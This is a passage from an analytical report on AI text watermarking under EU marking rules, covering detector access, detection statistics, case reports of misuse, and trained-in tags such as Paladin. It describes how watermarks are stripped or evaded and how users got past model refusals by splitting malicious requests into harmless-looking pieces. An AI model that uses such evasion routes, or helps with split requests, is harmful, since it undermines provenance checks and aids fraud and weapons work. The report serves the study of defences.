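Other exceptions cover light editing and changes that do not substantially alter what the user supplied. The Commission's examples include spelling and grammar correction and translation. Summaries still need a mark, and so do paraphrases that change the style, structure and meaning of a text. Output that only reproduces existing content, such as playlists and recommendations, is also exempt, and the wording would probably cover an exact copy of a passage too.

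The table compares these rules with the evidence on how much room each kind of output leaves for a watermark.

| Kind of output | Room for a watermark | European marking rules |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Little, apart from comments and some names | Outside the duty |
| Single words, captions and data labels | Almost none | Outside the duty |
| Spelling and grammar correction | Only in the corrections | Exempt |
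| Translation | Limited for token-by-token schemes | Exempt |
| Exact copies | Almost none | Probably outside the duty |
| Chains of thought | Unknown | Outside the duty |
| Messages between machines | Varies with the format | Outside the duty |
| Other text under 200 tokens, including short refusals | Varies, but there is little text to test | No watermark required by the Code |
| Long factual answers and form letters | Often little | Watermark required |
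| Long jailbroken prose | Probably a fair amount | Watermark required |

Watermarks are hard to detect in much of the text that the rules leave out, but the Commission justifies the exclusions by the purpose of the law, not by entropy. According to paragraph 67, the marking duty exists to help people distinguish AI-generated content, so as to address deception and manipulation and protect trust in information. It does not target content that is unrelated to this aim and that people will not perceive or are not meant to interpret, verify or act on.

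The scope of the marking duty fits this explanation. The duty doesn't cover a chain of thought or a message between two agents, though both can be long, varied prose with many free tokens. It does require a watermark in a 500-token list of exact dates, which may have almost no free tokens to carry it.

The guidelines do not discuss misuse in general, but their reasoning implies that the marking duty is not meant to trace every harmful use of AI. A program that encrypts a victim's files does its damage without anyone reading the source code, and a dangerous chemical procedure works regardless of who or what wrote it. The marks are also meant to show how a text was produced, not who created it, and the Commission states that a mark should not influence decisions about whether content is illegal.

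The exclusions apply regardless of whether a text is harmful or how the user obtained it. A provider must watermark a long fraudulent letter that a user obtained with a jailbreak, but has no duty to mark a malicious script from the same conversation. If someone running a propaganda campaign had a model translate existing articles, the translations would also be exempt.

Providers can mark more text than the EU rules require. Anthropic applies its watermark to all text from the supported models, including translations and the output of Claude Code. Claude's programs may therefore carry the watermark even though the rules exclude source code, but the rules give no assurance that anyone can detect it there.

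### Who may use the detectors

An investigator can use a watermark only if they have access to the detector. The Code of Practice requires signatories to provide detection free of charge, although services with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use in some cases. The general public should normally have access to detection if they may see a system's output.

As an exception, signatories may restrict detectors for free-form text to verified experts because the results can be misleading or have low confidence. These experts include regulators, law enforcement authorities, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups. The restriction is temporary and should end once more reliable methods become standard.

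Anthropic uses this option. Its text detector is in private preview, open to the kinds of organisation the Code names and to selected companies that have to check marks on their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act. A company that wants to know whether Claude wrote a suspicious email it received does not clearly fall into either group. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

Restricting access to a detector also makes the watermark harder to remove or forge. Someone with unlimited access can edit a text, test it and repeat until the mark disappears. A forger can use the same method to find which changes raise the score. The Code of Practice requires safeguards where uncontrolled access could compromise the watermark.

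An investigator with an anonymous text also has to know which company's detector to use. Each provider has its own key, so a negative result from one detector doesn't show whether the text carries another provider's watermark. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together through a standard interface that passes queries to the right detector, a shared detector, a public "signpost" in the content that identifies the provider, or an equivalent method. In plain text, a signpost hidden in the word choices would have to share the free tokens with the main watermark.

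Running many detectors on one text raises the risk of a false alarm. If 20 independent detectors each have a false positive rate of 1%, the chance that at least one flags an unwatermarked text is 18%. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, that chance falls to about 1 in 1,700. A threshold that is acceptable for one company's detector may therefore be too lenient for a shared service that runs many.

Under the Code, users can ask for a digitally signed copy of a detection result. It must include the time of the test and a hash, which is a short string computed from the text. An investigator could use it to prove later which text the detector examined. Signatories may also choose to show which parts of a document came from their system. That would help with a document that mixes watermarked explanation with program code of unknown origin, if the code contained enough evidence to test separately.

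Providers may log their output as an extra measure, but not as a replacement for the watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues note that logging may suit text. A log can identify an exact program or a one-line answer that no watermark detector could recognise. For source code, the detectors that performed best in experiments needed the original prompt, but the Code contains no general commitment to keep prompts.

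### Published detection rates

Neither Anthropic's August article nor its support page gives a detection rate or a false positive rate for any kind of text. Google's published tests of SynthID-Text used small research models on ELI5 questions, and its trial of Gemini measured ratings. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee's results for textGrain are theoretical. None of these sources gives separate detection rates for a deployed model's prose, code, factual answers, refusals and jailbroken output.

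Providers may have more detailed figures that they have not released. Under the Code of Practice, signatories must measure how detection accuracy varies with the length, diversity and meaning of the content. They must test on both their own system's text and other text, and include the effects of word substitution, paraphrasing and translation. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they can use their own.

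The Code requires providers to report these measurements but sets no target and does not require publication. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules, can request the compliance documents, and confidentiality rules protect any trade secrets in them. The tests need to cover only content that the system is intended to generate, so a provider could reasonably leave out jailbroken answers, which it trains its models not to write.

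The Code's glossary defines the error rate as the probability of wrongly classifying content as AI-generated. Read literally, this covers only false alarms, so a detector that never flagged anything would have an error rate of zero. But other parts of the Code require signatories to assess how accurately the detector finds the mark, so a complete report should also cover marked texts that the detector misses.

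Outside researchers who qualify for access to a provider's detector could produce some of the missing figures. They could generate harmless prose, code and refusals with the deployed model, submit them at matched lengths and count the detections. Testing jailbroken answers would probably require the provider's permission. The researchers would not need the key or the model's probabilities, and they would be measuring the watermark under the provider's actual serving software and detection threshold.

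## Case reports of misuse

AI companies regularly publish reports on accounts they have banned for fraud, hacking or propaganda. The reports seldom quote a text in full or give its length, but they often describe what the user asked for and where the result appeared. These details are enough to judge roughly whether a watermark could have helped.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the largest recent collection of case reports, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI published several shorter reports in the same year.

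### Five incidents

In Kenya, one person used Claude to prepare political posts in batches of exactly 50. The user supplied the talking points and hashtags, and often drafts, and asked for posts that looked like spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes similar requests from accounts, probably from China, that asked for comments in bulk with short character limits.

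A criminal network in Cambodia used ChatGPT to run romance, investment and gambling scams and to pose as the police. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the network generated and translated conversations with its targets on WhatsApp and Telegram. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar group that posed as law firms that recover stolen money and used ChatGPT mostly for translation. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that hacking groups were using AI in late 2025 to speed up phishing that first builds rapport with the target. Victims of such schemes probably receive many short messages rather than one long email.

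In the malicious code case, an Iran-linked user worked with Claude on a program that steals login credentials. The user started from an open-source tool and built a script that renamed identifiers, such as variable names, and inserted dummy functions. Names carry much of the watermark in code, so such a script could remove a good part of it. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the 832 accounts Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026 had used AI to write malware.

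The long articles come from a network of about 70 fake news sites, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Some were new, and others were politically slanted rewrites of real journalism. Every prompt specified a fixed format, an exact character limit and three or four links.

The closest case for harmful instructions involves a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group hid its purpose and split the work across sessions. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

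The table separates what the companies documented from what the form of each text suggests. The last column applies only if the text carried a watermark.

| Case | Documented: kind of text | Documented: changes and use | Inferred: length and freedom of wording | Inferred: who could have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts, Kenya | Batches of 50 posts with character counts | The model reworked human drafts, and fake accounts spread the message | Perhaps 40 tokens each, mostly free apart from names and hashtags | An approved researcher with a whole batch |
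| Fraud, Cambodia | Chat messages | The model translated some of them | Usually a few dozen tokens each, less free in translations | Victims have the messages but no detector |
| Malicious code, Iran-linked | A modified open-source program | A script renamed identifiers and added dummy functions | Long, but partly human-written and tightly constrained | Few people, since victims usually receive compiled code |
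| News articles, France | At least 8,913 articles with exact character limits | Many were rewrites, and fake news sites published them | Probably several hundred tokens, fairly free | Approved journalists and fact-checkers |
| Weapons software, Yemen | Guidance code and related research | The group split the work across sessions and carried out a field test | Long, with little freedom in the code and more in the explanations | Almost nobody, since outsiders would rarely see it |

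Watermarks are a poor fit for harmful instructions because the person who reads the instructions is usually the person who asked for them. Anthropic notes that governments and United Nations panels have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. A detector needs the text itself and cannot identify the origin of instructions from a rocket built with them.

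The incidents also suggest that users can get harmful output without jailbreak prompts. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that Russian-speaking users asked ChatGPT for malware in steps after it blocked their direct requests. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but did less well when the user broke a project into harmless-looking pieces. Detection experiments that used only jailbreak prompts would miss such cases.

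### Whether the text carried a watermark

The text in these incidents was almost certainly unmarked. Anthropic committed to marking the output of Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026, and later added older models. On 5 October 2026, OpenAI published its plans for a text watermark in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. The incidents therefore show what kinds of text a detector would have to handle, but not how well watermarks work against misuse.

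Some of the same users might still get unmarked text today, because OpenAI's watermark has narrower coverage than Claude's, which applies worldwide. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that developers who use OpenAI's API can opt in to watermarking, and that OpenAI would start marking ChatGPT text in the EU within weeks. Neither arrangement would be likely to cover a scam network in Cambodia. Several of the operators in these reports also used VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country.

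The European rules would not require a mark on much of this text either, because the posts and chat messages are under 200 tokens and the malware is source code.

Rijo also reports that the detector for OpenAI's watermark catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, and 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. If the scores behave like z-scores and the passages are all similar, a rate of 80% corresponds to an average score of about 3.2. At the stricter threshold of 4, the detector would then catch about 20% of the unedited passages.

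OpenAI's detector is available to researchers first, and Anthropic's to approved organisations. The target and the messaging service are the first to see a fraudulent message, but neither clearly qualifies for access to either detector, though the target could take the message to someone who does.

### Batches of posts and unedited articles

An investigator can make up for short texts by testing many of them together. If each post in a batch had 40 tokens and carried as much signal per token as the passages in OpenAI's test, one post would have an average score of only 1.4. The average score grows with the square root of the total length, so 50 posts tested together would average about 10. Even with a quarter of the words changed, the batch would average 4.3.

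Detection would be somewhat less reliable on real batches, because repeated hashtags and slogans add almost no evidence. Without the prompt, a SynthID-Text detector also cannot score the first four tokens of each post, which make up a tenth of all the tokens.

The investigator must also choose the posts for reasons unrelated to their scores, such as a shared hashtag or the dates when the accounts opened, because trying many groupings and keeping the highest score would cause false alarms. If only half of the 50 posts came from the model, the average would still be about 5, but this would show only that the batch contained the model's text, not which accounts had posted it.

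A campaign can also use several models. Anthropic began its Kenyan investigation after OpenAI tipped it off about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, which suggests that the operator had used ChatGPT too. Each company's detector would treat posts generated by the other's model as unmarked text.

The messages in a scam conversation are easier to pool because the victim knows that they all came from the same sender, though more than one writer may be behind that sender. In one Cambodian romance scam, an automated chatbot passed its targets to human operators, who used ChatGPT for some of their messages.

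Of the five cases, the fake news sites are the most favorable for detecting a watermark, because long articles can be tested without pooling. Many of the articles are several times as long as the 250-token web texts in which Chen and colleagues usually detected SynthID-Text. However, most of the detection experiments used English, and these articles appeared in about 20 languages.

Many operators also publish what the model wrote with few or no changes. In an operation linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, a user generated seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X with matching text. Anthropic found a post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa that matched Claude's output exactly.

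Some operators make changes meant to hide AI use that would barely affect a watermark. In an operation that placed articles on African news websites, one published text had lost its em-dashes, which many readers associate with AI. If a 600-token article loses ten dashes, and the watermark at each token depends on the previous four, at most 50 tokens, or about 8%, lose their signal. Other users asked the model to make its writing sound more human, which doesn't remove a watermark either because the sampler also marks the new wording.

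These examples support using watermarks to defend against careless people who produce a lot of text. They probably make such people look more common than they are, because investigators can match a published text to a model's output only if the text has not changed much.

### Provider logs

None of the incidents described here was discovered through a watermark. OpenAI got tips about the Cambodian network from WhatsApp and about the African news articles from Meta. Anthropic found the French network during its existing work on influence operations. The companies then examined the accounts' prompts and the responses they received, and in several cases compared these with posts on public websites.

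For unedited text, an exact match in a provider's records is usually better evidence than a watermark, even for a handful of short posts. The six Rybar tweets would contain about 240 tokens at 40 tokens each. On the same assumptions as before, their average pooled score would be 3.5, below the threshold of 4. OpenAI's records, however, linked each tweet to the prompt and account that produced it.

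Anthropic states that neither its watermark nor the key contains anything that would identify a user, an organisation or a conversation. Even after a positive result, police who wanted to know who had requested a text would still need the company's records.

However, logs can point to the wrong person. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole an AI access key from one organisation and used it for about three weeks to attack others. The account records would have led investigators first to the organisation whose key was stolen. Logs also help only if the provider has kept the text and the investigator knows which provider to ask. A watermark detector could identify the provider, which may be the most practical use of a watermark in a criminal investigation.

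The reliance on logs also affects which cases become public. A company can report only the accounts it has noticed, and heavy, repeated use is easier to notice than a single fraudulent letter. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. The reports are therefore good evidence that a certain kind of misuse happens, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. They also reveal little about people who do not use the company's models.

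### Open-weight models

OpenAI saw indirect evidence that a user turned to other models after ChatGPT refused a request. The user, who was linked to Chinese law enforcement, had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. About two weeks after the refusal, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. OpenAI found matching posts online that did not seem to come from its models. Other reports by the user mentioned experiments with locally run models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

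DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 are open-weight models. Their developers have published the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The green list, the Gumbel rule and the tournament are all part of the sampling software, which anyone running the model on their own computer can replace. If they do, a larger boost or more tournament layers would make no difference, because the watermarking rule would never run.

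In December 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the leading closed ones. That lag may matter for the hardest tasks, such as developing weapons software or breaking into networks with little supervision, but it matters much less for fake comments or translated scam messages, which even older models can write.

According to Anthropic, a consultant used Claude to build a mass surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished platform runs on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but this did not affect the platform. The platform's reports about people would not contain a Claude watermark, because local models write them.

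People who could use open-weight models do not always choose them. The Chinese operations that OpenAI described in June 2026 wrote their posts with ChatGPT, and the company could not determine why. Watermarks on closed models can still help detect misuse by people who prefer those models for their quality or convenience.

### Paladin and marks trained into the weights

A mark trained into the weights, like the one that Gloaguen and colleagues tested on harmful text, does not depend on the sampler. Pang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Paladin*, apply this idea to phishing emails. They imagine a seller who downloads an open-weight model and turns it into a service for criminals. The defence works as follows:

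1. Before releasing the model, the developer trains it to add a hidden tag to its reply whenever a request contains a certain trigger.
2. The training also includes ordinary emails without the tag, so that the model behaves normally on other requests.
3. The developer releases the model without revealing the tag to its users.
4. Email filters look for the tag in incoming messages.

In the simplest version, the trigger is the phrase "phishing email", and the tag is a zero-width space, an invisible character, after "Dear" or "Subject". A filter can find it with a basic text search. Because the tag does not depend on the choice of words, it works on a two-line email as well as a long one. But software that strips invisible characters removes the tag, and anyone who knows about it can add it to a legitimate email.

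A subtler version, which resembles a watermark, slightly changes the model's word choices, mainly where several words are plausible. The detector compares the text's probability under the tagged model with its probability under the original. This takes several hundred times as long as the text search and requires access to both models.

Pang and colleagues tested three open-weight models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5) and three training methods. With the simplest trigger and tag, nearly 100% of both the phishing emails and the harmless ones were classified correctly after ordinary supervised training. Accuracy was about 80% with the subtler tags, although the paper's abstract reports over 90% for all versions.

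The simple version worked much worse when the request did not contain the phrase "phishing email". A criminal could instead ask for a bank email that encourages the reader to click a link. The table shows the share of phishing emails the detector found from such requests, across four training settings for each model.

| Training method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 0.4–14% | 1–5% | 1–8% |
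| Training on pairs of better and worse replies | 44–92% | 82–99% | 35–43% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct tags | 29–43% | 37–55% | 30–36% |

The best result, Llama 3's high detection rate on phishing, is weak evidence that the model tags phishing selectively. In the main test, the same training method led the detector to flag more than 80% of Llama 3's harmless emails, so the model had probably learned to tag nearly every email.

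Pang and colleagues tested whether the tags survive further training by retraining the models on 250 phishing emails without tags. They made five passes through the emails and trained only a small set of added parameters. Detection of the simplest tags fell by more than 30%, while detection of the other versions changed little. They attribute the good results partly to the attacker's limited resources.

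They also concede that a seller who knows about the tags can easily remove them with further training. Their experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that some trained-in marks survive light retraining by someone who does not know they are there. The tags would be hard to keep secret if many email services had to know what to look for. A seller could also switch to another open-weight model, including any older version that its developer released without a tag and can no longer recall.
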